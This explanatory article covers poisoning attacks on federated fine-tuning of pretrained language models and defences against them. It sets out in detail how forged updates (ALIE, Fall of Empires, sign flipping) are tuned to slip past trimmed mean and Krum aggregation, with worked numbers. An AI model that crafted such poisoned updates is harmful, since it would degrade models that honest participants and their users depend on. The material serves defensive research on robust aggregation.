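# Poisoning attacks on fine-tuning of pretrained language models, and how their accuracy cost is measured against a clean baseline

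## Fine-tuning a language model with contributors who may be hostile

Federated fine-tuning lets several parties adapt one language model to a task without sharing their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a new shared model. Because the server never receives the examples, it cannot directly check whether a party trained honestly, or trained at all. A party that exploits this to damage the shared model is carrying out a poisoning attack. Researchers usually measure the damage by running the same fine-tuning with and without the attack and comparing the two models' accuracy, the share of test examples each classifies correctly. The run without the attack is the clean baseline. Its accuracy minus the accuracy under attack is the accuracy gap, in percentage points.

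### The model, and what fine-tuning changes

The models that matter most here are pretrained encoders. An encoder is a language model that turns a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that a classifier can use as input. "Pretrained" means that the model was trained on general text before being used for a particular task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard method in *BERT*. They picked 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random, masked most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the text on both sides. This requires no labels, so the training text can be very large. BERT was trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia.

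RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) has the same architecture as BERT but received more training, on 160 GB of text instead of 16 GB. Like BERT, it learns by predicting hidden words, but it drops BERT's second training task, which was to judge whether two passages belong together. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on labelled examples of one task. The recipe of Devlin and colleagues updates every parameter of the encoder and adds only a small output layer, which turns the passage's vector into one score per class. This takes at most a few hours on a single graphics processor, far less compute than pretraining. Because full fine-tuning updates every parameter, a hostile contributor can influence all of them.

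The new output layer starts from random numbers, which is a problem when examples are scarce. For a two-class task it adds 2,048 weights to RoBERTa-large, and a "few-shot" experiment may have only 32 labelled examples to set them with. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, avoid the new layer by rewriting classification as the fill-in-the-blank exercise that the encoder already knows. Take the review "No reason to watch it." They append "It was ___." and compare how strongly the model favours "great" and "terrible" for the blank. If h is the encoder's vector at the blank, and w(y) is the vector that the model already holds for the word standing for class y, then

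p(y | passage) = exp(w(y) · h) / Σ exp(w(y′) · h),

where the sum runs over the words for all the classes. Fine-tuning then adjusts the existing parameters to raise the probability of the right word.

Three tasks recur in the experiments on RoBERTa-large:

- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- SNLI gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The words for the blank are "Yes", "No" and "Maybe".
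- TREC sorts questions by the type of answer they call for: an abbreviation, an entity, a description, a person, a place or a number.

Gao and colleagues measured how well RoBERTa-large does on each of them with different amounts of training. The figures are percentages of test examples classified correctly. The last column comes from ordinary fine-tuning with an output layer, and the two before it come from prompts.

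| Task | Classes | Training examples available | Always guessing the commonest class | Prompt, no fine-tuning | Prompt, 16 examples per class | All training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 6,920 | 50.9 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| SNLI | 3 | 549,367 | 33.8 | 49.5 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| TREC | 6 | 5,452 | 18.8 | 32.0 | 84.8 | 97.4 |

The starting points matter a good deal for reading an accuracy gap. On SST-2 the model is right more than four times in five before anyone has fine-tuned it. Imagine an attack that simply stops the fine-tuning from getting anywhere. With 16 examples per class it would cost about 9 points on SST-2 and about 53 on TREC, although the attacker achieved exactly the same thing in both cases. (An attack that pushes the model below its starting point can of course cost more.)

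The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. When Gao and colleagues swapped the two words, so that "terrible" stood for a positive review, accuracy on SST-2 after fine-tuning fell from 92.7 to 83.2 percent. On SNLI, putting the blank after both sentences lowered accuracy from 77.2 to 65.8 percent. Because the prompt alone can cause differences this large, an attacked run and its baseline have to use the same one.

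### One round of federated fine-tuning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning with mobile phones in mind, where the useful data (messages, photos, everything a person types) is private and often too bulky to upload. They call the participants clients. Training goes in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model.
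2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own examples for a set number of passes.
3. Each client sends its changed model back. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server averages what it has received, and the average is the model for the next round.

The averaging step weights each client's model by the client's share of the data. If client k holds n(k) of the n examples and returns the model w(k), the new model is the sum of (n(k)/n) · w(k) over the clients. Clients can send the change to the model instead, which gives the same result, and "update" refers to either.

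In most of machine learning, an epoch is a full pass over the training data, but many papers on federated training use "global epoch" to mean a single round, which is one exchange between the clients and the server. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, 2025) uses the term this way when it reports fine-tuning RoBERTa-large for 20,000 global epochs on SST-2 and SNLI and 40,000 on TREC.

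The round counts are high because each client sends less information than in ordinary training. Ordinary training computes a gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which the error on the training examples rises fastest, and moves the model in the opposite direction. Egger and colleagues instead use a method from Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, that uses less memory. A client shifts all the parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures the error each time. The difference between the two errors indicates which way to move along that direction, and how far. A shared random seed gives every client the same direction, so each client can report its result as a single number.

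A single random direction carries little information, so the method needs many steps. Malladi and colleagues ran 100,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary fine-tuning, and in their preliminary experiments the method worked only with prompts. Even without an attacker, it was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, by nearly 6 points on SNLI. On RoBERTa-large, it reached 93.3 percent on SST-2, 83.0 on SNLI and 94.3 on TREC, against 93.9, 88.7 and 97.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

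### What an attacker wants, does and knows

A participant that may misbehave in any way is usually called a Byzantine client. The term comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine failure is arbitrary behaviour by some of the machines. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied the idea to the kind of training described above, where an honest client sends a gradient estimate computed from its own data and a Byzantine client may send any vector. A Byzantine client need not be malicious, since a stalled process can also produce a harmful update. A defence that withstands the worst possible update also withstands accidental ones.

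A malicious contributor may want either to lower the model's accuracy across the board or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) studied both in *A Little Is Enough* and thought the first "not very interesting", since the attacker gains nothing later on and the server will notice. In the training procedure they describe, the server tests the shared model after every round, so a collapse in accuracy would be obvious. Their point about motives is fair, but their argument is weaker when the attacker is a competitor who profits from the failure itself, or when the loss is small enough to be blamed on a hard dataset. Accuracy gaps measure success only at the first goal, because a good backdoor produces hardly any gap.

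An attacker can forge its update by computing a harmful vector and sending it in place of a training result. It can also corrupt its training data, for instance by changing the labels, and then follow the protocol exactly. Forging is at least as powerful, because a forger can send any update that corrupted data would produce. But corrupting data doesn't require tampering with any software, so someone who only supplies labels to an honest client could do it.

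Researchers disagree most about how much the attacker knows. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine clients can work together and know everything, including the server's rule for combining updates and every honest client's update. Egger and colleagues assume the same, with fewer than half of the clients hostile. This assumption makes sense for testing a defence, because a defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything should withstand one who knows less, but it is doubtful that real attackers know this much. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, point out that an attacker who needs the honest updates has to wait for the slowest client to finish, and so risks missing the deadline for its own upload. They think it more realistic that an attacker knows the shared model and the data of the clients it controls.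 Even this limited knowledge can be very useful to an attacker. The attacker of Baruch and colleagues sees only the data of corrupted participants and uses it to estimate what the honest ones are likely to send.

Poisoning changes a model during training, and the harm then falls on people who give it normal inputs. For this reason, a poisoning experiment that looks for lost accuracy uses an unaltered test set. Evasion, a better-known attack, leaves the trained model alone and alters an input so that the model misreads it, for example by changing a few words in a review. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of a system's life at which they happen, and a summary of its taxonomy from the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, lists evasion and poisoning as separate classes. Backdoors share some features of both, since the attacker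 plants them during training and triggers them later with a special input, but that input would do nothing without the poisoned training.

### Why one client is enough to control an average

Suppose n clients send the updates V₁ to Vₙ, the server takes the plain average, and client n is hostile. It wants the average to equal some vector U of its own choosing. It sends n·U − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁), and the server computes

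(1/n) · [V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁ + n·U − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁)] = U.

An attacker can cancel out the honest updates. Suppose four clients update a single parameter. The three honest ones send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which add up to 3, and the attacker wants the model to move by −5. It sends −23, so the total is −20 and the average is −5. Blanchard and colleagues prove that this works for any weighted sum in which every client has a nonzero weight, so weighting clients by dataset size does not prevent it. Adding more honest clients does not prevent it either, because the attacker can send a larger update.

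The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other updates and can send any update it likes. Without the first assumption, the attacker loses precision but can still do enormous damage, because a large enough vector dominates the average. Limiting what the attacker can send is a better defence, since an update of −23 is easy to notice among values close to 1. Robust aggregation rules rely on this difference. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

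Many systems have no such protection. Chen and colleagues examined fourteen software platforms for federated learning, nine from companies and five from universities, and found that only three offered a robust rule.

### When honest clients disagree

A rule for detecting odd updates works only if honest updates look alike, which depends on how the data is spread over the clients. In an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") split, every client's examples are a random sample of the same pool. As McMahan and colleagues explain, the training error that a client measures on its own data then equals, on average, the error on everybody's data together. This fails in a non-i.i.d. split, where one client's error can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the error on everybody's data. Real data is normally non-i.i.d., since the data on a person's phone reflects that person's habits.

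Experimenters produce uneven splits artificially, usually with the Dirichlet distribution, which draws random shares that add up to one. For each label, Egger and colleagues draw the share of that label's examples that goes to each client. A parameter α, which they set to 1 and 0.1, controls how uneven the shares are. The split approaches i.i.d. as α grows without limit, and small values give the difficult cases. With twelve clients, two randomly drawn examples with the same label belong to the same client about 8 percent of the time under an even split, 15 percent with α = 1, and 50 percent with α = 0.1, where each label belongs mostly to a couple of clients.

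If an honest client holds almost nothing but negative reviews, its update pushes the model towards answering "terrible" and looks like sabotage next to the others. Uneven data also makes real sabotage harder to detect. If three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one parameter, a hostile −1 stands out. If their data is uneven and they send −1.5, 0.5 and 4, the honest average is still 1, but the same −1 now lies inside the honest range, and nothing in these four numbers alone justifies rejecting it. The server can also make the opposite mistake. As Egger and colleagues note, a robust rule may discard or shrink a legitimate update because it comes from unusual data, and the model then loses what it could have learned only from that client.

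Uneven data helps some attackers more than others. The attacker that Baruch and colleagues describe estimates the average and spread of the honest updates from its own clients, so it relies on those clients being representative. If the data is split unevenly, they may not be, and the estimate can be well off. An attacker who sees all the updates doesn't depend on such an estimate, so it benefits fully from the wider spread that uneven data produces. The RoBERTa-large experiments of Egger and colleagues combine uneven data with an all-seeing attacker, and are therefore a harder test of the defence than either condition alone.

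## How a server limits the influence of hostile updates

A published accuracy under attack nearly always applies to one attack and one rule for combining the updates. The same attack can look harmless or devastating depending on the rule. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) trained an image classifier on data split unevenly (α = 0.3) among ten clients, three of them hostile. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 10. ALIE shifts an update by a small amount, sign flipping reverses it, and the noise attack replaces it with large random numbers.

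| Rule | ALIE | Sign flipping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 68.1 | 55.1 | 9.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 | 47.2 | 9.6 |
| Median | 49.2 | 46.9 | 71.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 | 55.2 | 72.6 |

Under plain averaging, noise destroys the model and ALIE is the mildest of the three attacks. Under Multi-Krum, which averages only the updates that Krum ranks best, the order is reversed. An attack's strength therefore depends heavily on the server's aggregation rule.

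### Trimmed mean

Suppose n clients send updates V₁ to Vₙ, and b of the clients are hostile. The plain mean, (V₁ + … + Vₙ)/n, tolerates no hostile clients at all, since one is enough to control it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed an alternative that treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values it received for that parameter, so that x(1) ≤ … ≤ x(n), deletes the k smallest and the k largest, and averages the rest:

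trimmed mean = [x(k+1) + … + x(n−k)] / (n − 2k).

The rule tolerates any number of hostile clients up to k, and k must be less than half of n.

In an example with twelve clients and one parameter, nine honest clients send the values 1 through 9, which average 5, and three hostile clients send −100. The plain mean is (45 − 300)/12 = −21.25. With k = 3, the server deletes the three lowest values (the −100s) and the three highest (the honest 7, 8 and 9), then averages 1 through 6 to get 3.5. The result would be the same if the hostile clients sent any other values below 1, however low. If they sent values above 9, it would be 6.5. Whatever they send, the result stays between 3.5 and 6.5.

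Trimming thus limits the damage but does not remove it. Because the attack could come from either end, the server trims both, and the honest values that remain are skewed towards the attacker's side. An attacker can repeat this in every round. Egger and colleagues used the same calculation in their experiments on RoBERTa-large, with twelve clients, three of them hostile, k = 3, and one number per client for each random direction.

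In actual training, robust aggregation also recovers part of the accuracy lost to an attack. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a quarter of the clients were hostile. Accuracy was 84 percent without an attack. Under attack, it levelled off at 65 to 68 percent with plain averaging and reached 76.7 percent with a robust rule.

The cap disappears if k is too small. With k = 2 in the example, one −100 remains and the result is −9, and the attacker can make that result as low as it likes. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that underestimating the number of hostile clients can make the error arbitrarily large. The trimmed mean's accuracy of 9.6 percent in the noise column above suggests that the server may have deleted fewer than three values at each end, since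 deleting three would have kept every parameter within the honest range.

The name also covers more than one rule. Baruch and colleagues list three variants, and the one they attack keeps the n − 2b values nearest to the median. That variant also gives 3.5 in the twelve-client example, but the variants can give different results on lopsided data.

### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, chooses the one update it keeps by giving each a score,

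s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the n − b − 2 updates closest to Vᵢ. The server uses the update with the lowest score. Counting only the closest updates is essential. If the score included all of them, one hostile client could send a remote vector that drags the centre of the whole group away, and an accomplice could send exactly that centre and win.

The proof by Blanchard and colleagues requires 2b + 2 < n, which allows at most four hostile clients out of twelve. It also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, with a spread small compared with the gradient.

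In the example, each score covers seven neighbours. A client that sent −100 has two neighbours at distance zero and five more than 100 away, so its score exceeds 50,000 and Krum does not select it. The clients that sent 4, 5 and 6 tie at 44, and Krum breaks the tie by choosing the lowest client number. If the three hostile clients all send 1 instead, the honest client that sent 2 has more close neighbours and gets the lowest score (18). Krum then outputs 2, which is 3 away from the honest average, twice the largest error that the trimmed mean allows.

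Krum has another weakness when updates contain many parameters. It compares whole vectors, so a large change to one parameter can be masked by small differences in millions of others, as Baruch and colleagues point out. The trimmed mean would discard that change because it is computed separately for each parameter.

### A common measure of robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a definition that makes such rules comparable. A rule R is (b, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set H of n − b of them,

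‖R(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|H|) · Σ ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²,

where V̄ is the average over H and the sum runs over H. The inequality has to hold for every possible H because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest clients' vectors. The right side is κ times the variance of those vectors, so the definition allows more error when they differ more. If all honest clients send the same vector, a robust rule must return it, but if their vectors are far apart, the rule's output can be far from their average and still satisfy the definition.

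In the example, the honest variance is 60/9, or about 6.7. The trimmed mean's squared error is 1.5² = 2.25, about a third of that variance. The plain mean's squared error is about 689 in this example and has no upper limit in general, so no κ exists for the plain mean. Allouah and colleagues derived the following guarantees, and the last column gives their values for three hostile clients among twelve.

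| Rule | Hostile clients tolerated | κ | κ for 3 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | none | none exists | none exists |
| Trimmed mean (k = b) | fewer than half | 6b/(n−2b) · [1 + b/(n−2b)] | 4.5 |
| Krum, slightly modified | fewer than half | 6 · [1 + b/(n−2b)] | 9 |
| Limit for any rule | fewer than half | at least b/(n−2b) | at least 0.5 |

As the hostile share shrinks, the trimmed mean's κ goes to zero, while Krum's stays near 6 because Krum always returns a single client's update, which differs from the average even when every client is honest. These values describe the worst case, and the attack in the example stays far below the 4.5 that the trimmed mean's guarantee allows.

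The same κ limits how good the final model can be. For training with exact gradients, Allouah and colleagues show that the squared gradient of the honest clients' average error is at most 4κG² + C/T, where T is the number of rounds, C depends on the starting model and the smoothness of the error, and G² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients. The squared gradient would be zero at an optimum. More rounds reduce C/T but do not change 4κG².

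When data is uneven, even a hostile share below half can be too large. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, allow the variance among honest gradients to be as large as G² plus B² times the squared length of the average honest gradient. Under that assumption, no algorithm can guarantee anything once the hostile share exceeds 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half when B = 0 and one third when B = 1. The hostile share of one quarter in the RoBERTa-large experiments is within the limit only if B² is at most 2.

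### The price when nobody attacks

Yin and colleagues remark that a server that ignored its clients and always output zero would be immune to attack, but it would learn nothing. Robust rules can also prevent some learning, even without an attack. Suppose there are twelve honest clients: nine send 0, and the three that hold examples of a rare class send 4. The average is 1. With k = 3, the trimmed mean deletes all three 4s and three of the 0s, and returns 0. If this happens in every round, the model never learns the rare class.

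This is the largest squared error possible, relative to the variance, for those settings. With no attacker, the trimmed mean satisfies the definition with κ = k/(n − k), which is one third here, and the squared error in the example (1) is one third of the variance (3). Chen, Zhang and Huang describe the trade-off: a larger k protects against more attackers but increases this worst-case error.

Limiting the influence of hostile updates usually lowers accuracy only slightly when clients hold a similar mix of examples, because honest clients' updates then differ only through random sampling. More examples per client reduce this variation, but not the differences that arise when clients hold different kinds of examples.

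Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how much accuracy Krum and the median lose when there are no attackers. They used twenty clients and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and made some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8 percent whether the data were split evenly or unevenly among the clients. Krum and the median came within about a point of that with an even split, but with an uneven split Krum fell to 89.9 percent and the median to 80.4, because the models learned only the two or three most common digits. In a simple case that shows why, half the clients send +1 and the other half send −1. The average is about 0, but Krum and the median must return +1 or −1.

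Centred clipping, which shortens long updates instead of deleting them, avoided this loss and also scored 98.8 on the uneven split. The loss can also be small. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), the trimmed mean had an error rate of 8 percent on MNIST without an attack, compared with 6 percent for the plain mean. Al-Masri calls this loss the "robustness tax". If the clean baseline is plain averaging without an attack, the loss caused by the defence is wrongly attributed to the attacker.

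### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues try to make honest updates more alike before a robust rule sees them. Their method, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the n − b updates closest to it, itself included:

Yᵢ = (1/(n − b)) · (sum of the n − b updates nearest to Vᵢ).

The server then applies the trimmed mean or Krum to Y₁, …, Yₙ. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for such experiments, treats computing Y₁, …, Yₙ as a "pre-aggregation" step that can precede any robust rule.

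If nine honest clients send the values 1 to 9 and three hostile clients each send −100, the nine values closest to any honest value, including itself, are the honest ones. Replacing each value with the average of its nine closest values turns every honest value into 5 and each −100 into −31. The trimmed mean then returns 5, the honest average.

That success depends on the hostile values being far from the honest ones. If the hostile clients send −0.5, they are among the nearest neighbours of the clients that sent 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they lower those clients' averages. The trimmed mean after mixing is then about 3.4, slightly worse than the 3.5 it gives without mixing. Mixing also doesn't help the rare class in the earlier example. The three 4s become 1.33, the nine 0s stay at 0, and the trimmed mean is still 0. Egger and colleagues also tested attacks tuned to mixing.

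Mixing also assumes that the server can compare individual updates and knows an upper limit on b that is below half of n. The trimmed mean and Krum need individual updates too. Secure aggregation hides these updates by using cryptography to reveal only the combined update. Four of the nine company platforms that Chen and colleagues examined support it.

An older method, bucketing, averages updates in random groups. Karimireddy and colleagues show that this makes honest inputs more alike but can multiply the share of inputs that are hostile. If a server pairs up twelve clients at random, three hostile clients can corrupt three of the six averages, and no aggregation rule works when half its inputs are hostile. Mixing keeps the number of inputs the same and groups updates by how close they are to each other instead of at random.

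For a rule with coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing gives a coefficient of at most 8b/(n − b) · (κ + 1). This is an improvement for Krum when few clients are hostile. With three hostile clients out of twelve, however, the bound is about 27, worse than Krum's 9 without mixing, so the evidence for mixing at such shares comes from experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them hostile, and very uneven data (α = 0.1). The table gives the highest accuracy reached during training, in percent. Plain averaging without an attack reached 98.0.

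| Attack | Krum | Mixing, then Krum | Trimmed mean | Mixing, then trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 10.2 | 78.3 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| Fall of Empires (a rescaled, usually reversed average) | 10.3 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 79.9 |
| Label flipping | 12.8 | 93.1 | 36.9 | 94.8 |
| Sign flipping | 51.2 | 82.4 | 27.5 | 84.8 |

Mixing helps in every row, often greatly, though ALIE still lowers accuracy by 19 points under the better of the two mixed rules. Egger and colleagues got less uniform results when they trained a simple classifier on MNIST with forty clients, ten of them hostile. They write that mixing improved robustness to all the standard attacks, but when they combined their low-communication method with the trimmed mean, mixing lowered accuracy under sign flipping from 71.2 to 59.2 percent. Without mixing, the same combination kept accuracy at or above 69.9 percent under every attack they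 tried, the highest minimum in their comparison. They chose the trimmed mean for RoBERTa-large.

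## Attacks that forge the update: A Little Is Enough, Fall of Empires and sign flipping

In the twelve-client example, the trimmed mean stays between 3.5 and 6.5 whatever the three hostile clients send. An attacker facing such a rule can do only limited damage in one round. But it chooses which way to push, and it can push again in the next round. The three best-known forged updates differ mainly in that choice, and Egger and colleagues write all of them in one form:

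hostile update = V̄ + ω · a.

Here V̄ is the average of the honest updates, a is the direction of the push, and the multiplier ω sets its size. In "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE), a is σ, the vector of each parameter's standard deviation across the honest updates. In Fall of Empires (FOE) and in sign flipping, a is −V̄, so the push goes directly against the honest average.

### How ALIE chooses its offset

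Earlier attackers sent vectors far from the honest ones, and defences looked for these. Baruch and colleagues asked how far a value can be from the honest average without being detected. They assume that the honest values of each parameter follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They consider a server that averages the values nearest to the median, so the attacker wants its own value to be the median.

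Suppose the attacker controls m of n workers and has them all send the same value, somewhat above μ. That value is the median if a majority of all workers send it or something higher. The attacker therefore needs

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest workers whose values happen to lie even higher (the brackets mean rounding down). The attack has four steps:

1. Train honestly on the corrupted workers' data, and estimate μ and σ for each parameter from the results.
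2. Compute s.
3. Find the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below μ + zσ.
4. Send μ + zσ for every parameter, from every corrupted worker.

Baruch and colleagues give an example with 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted. Then s = 26 − 24 = 2, (n − s)/n = 0.96, and a table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.75. With twelve clients, three of them hostile, s = 7 − 3 = 4, (n − s)/n = 8/12, and z is about 0.43. A smaller hostile group needs more honest workers with values beyond its own, so its value has to stay closer to the average.

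Step 3 wrongly takes the share of all n workers, although only the n − m honest ones follow the distribution. In the first example, 4 percent of the 26 honest workers is about one worker, not the two that the attacker needs. A reviewer of the version that Baruch and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS quotes a different limit, (n − m − s)/(n − m), which counts only honest workers. This limit lowers z from 1.75 to about 1.43 in the first example and from 0.43 to 0.14 in the second.

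For example, the honest values 1 to 9 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.58, so z = 0.43 gives a hostile value of 6.11. Only three honest values lie above it, one fewer than s requires. With z = 0.14, the hostile value is 5.36, which has four honest values above it and is the median. A paper that reports results for "ALIE" without stating z could therefore mean either attack, and their offsets differ by a factor of three.

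The same vector can also get past Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. If honest updates have the same standard deviation σ in each of the model's d parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ², because each varies independently around the average. The squared distance between the hostile vector and an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ². For any z below 1, the hostile vector is therefore closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other, and its identical copies, at distance zero, lower its Krum score further.

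The accuracy of the estimates in step 1 depends on how many workers the attacker controls. An average estimated from 24 workers has a standard error of about 0.2σ, which is small next to an offset of 1.75σ. With three workers the error is about 0.58σ, larger than the 0.43σ offset the attacker is trying to add. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers asked how many workers make a "representative" portion, and whether the corrupted workers in the experiments could see the others' data. An attacker who controls only three workers has to see the honest updates to carry out the attack in its precise form.

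### What ALIE did in 2019

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on two image tasks with 51 workers. Without an attack, their network for MNIST's handwritten digits had about 80,000 parameters and reached 96.1 percent accuracy. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, had about a million parameters and reached 59.6 percent. They first had every worker shift every parameter by z standard deviations, with no defence, to see how large a shift does harm. The table gives the highest accuracy reached, in percent.

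| Shift in standard deviations | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5 | 77.8 | 17.5 |

A shift of half a standard deviation was enough to cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than half. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to their difficulty. In their explanation, the workers' updates soon become similar on easy digits, so a standard deviation is a small amount, but the updates continue to differ on harder images.

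A Little Is Enough then corrupted only some workers, 12 of the 51 on MNIST (with z = 1.5) and about a fifth on CIFAR-10 (with z = 1). On both tasks, plain averaging resisted the attack best and Krum worst. On CIFAR-10, averaging lost 28 percent of the clean accuracy and Krum lost 66 percent. Krum did badly because it selected the hostile vector and used nothing else, whereas averaging diluted it. On MNIST, 24 percent of the workers shifted their updates by 1.5 standard deviations, which moves the average by only 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36 standard deviations. The trimmed mean came second. Bulyan, which uses Krum to pick candidates and then averages those nearest the median, came third, because corrupted workers can make up nearly half of the candidates when they are a quarter of all workers.

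These results do not quite test the derivation, because the experiments used a larger shift than it gives. For 12 corrupted workers out of 51, the preprint's formula gives z ≈ 0.6 and the corrected one about 0.36. Baruch and colleagues used 1.5, which they based on the example with 24 corrupted workers out of 50. The experiments therefore show that a shift of 1.5 standard deviations can defeat these rules, but they don't show how much harm the smaller shifts would have done. In the abstract of the conference paper, Baruch and colleagues also say that the variance between workers has to be high enough for an attacker to exploit.

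### Reversing the direction of learning

FOE exploits a different weakness. A robust rule guarantees that its output lies within some distance of the honest average, but Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Fall of Empires* that training depends on the output's direction. A small step reduces the error only if the inner product of the server's aggregate and the true gradient is positive. The inner product is the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products, and it is positive when they point broadly the same way. As training nears an optimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the distance that the guarantee allows need not shrink with it. At some point that distance is large enough for an attacker to make the inner product negative.

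In this attack, every hostile client sends −ε · V̄, where ε is positive. In the notation above, ε = ω − 1. Sign flipping is the case ε = 1, which needs no tuning because the attacker reverses the honest average.

Which ε works depends on the aggregation rule, and a large one works against the median. Xie and colleagues give an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two hostile clients send −4 and −2, making the median of all five −0.1, so the step for that parameter goes the wrong way. The hostile values can be far from the honest ones because the attack doesn't need the median to land on them, only to shift down to the lowest honest value.

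An attack on Krum needs a small ε, because Krum gives distant vectors a bad score. In the second example from Xie and colleagues, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three hostile clients send −0.1. Each hostile value is identical to two others and close to two honest values, so it scores 0.0244, while the best honest score is 0.0304. Krum picks the lowest score and returns −0.1, although the honest average is about 0.22. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a very long reversed vector, and Krum withstood it. According to Xie and colleagues, that test missed the weakness because the vector was too long.

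Fall of Empires proves a theorem for the median when honest clients outnumber hostile ones by one. If every entry of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest clients and σ is a lower limit on the spread of each parameter, some hostile vectors make the expected inner product negative. With 13 honest clients, the threshold is about 0.29σ. For Krum, the paper proves that the attack succeeds if the number of honest clients exceeds 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 and the distances between honest gradients meet some conditions. This threshold is 20 honest clients for ε = 1 and 884 for ε = 0.1.

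In practice the attack succeeded with far fewer. Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and began the attack after training had made some progress. With 12 hostile workers, the median failed at both positive values of ε they tried (0.1 and 10). Training with the median also stalled when the hostile workers sent zeros. With 11 hostile workers, Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood 10. These hostile shares are close to the maximum that each rule can tolerate, so the results are weaker evidence about a server where a quarter of the clients are hostile.

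If the rule's output differs from V̄ by less than the length of V̄, their inner product is positive, so the attack has not reversed the update. Under the definition of robustness with coefficient κ, this holds as long as κ times the variance of the honest updates is below ‖V̄‖². Gaucher and colleagues split the possible error into two parts, κG² and κB²‖V̄‖². Only the second shrinks as training converges. If κB² is below 1, the guarantee rules out reversal while ‖V̄‖² exceeds κG²/(1 − κB²), but not once it falls below that level. An attack of this kind may therefore do little harm early in training and later keep the model from improving further.

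### Searching for the multiplier

A search has largely replaced taking z from the normal table and using a fixed ε. Allouah and colleagues use "optimized versions" of ALIE and FOE, and Egger and colleagues describe the procedure. In each round, the attacker tries a range of values for ω. For each value, it forms the hostile update, applies the server's rule to the honest and hostile updates together, and measures how far the output is from V̄. It then sends the hostile update that produced the greatest distance.

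The optimised ALIE shares little with the original beyond the direction σ. It is no longer designed to be the median or to stay within the honest range, and it requires full knowledge of the honest updates and the server's rule. Older experiments with attacks of the same names used fixed values. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), for instance, the attacker sends the average minus one standard deviation for ALIE, and −0.1 times the average for FOE.

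Egger and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST with their low-communication method, nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean. FOE left accuracy at 74.0 percent when it was optimised for the trimmed mean alone, and at 58.9 percent when the search also included the mixing step. The same change lowered accuracy under ALIE only from 90.3 to 88.9 percent. Optimising an attack against only part of a defence can therefore overstate the defence's accuracy under attack by about 15 points.

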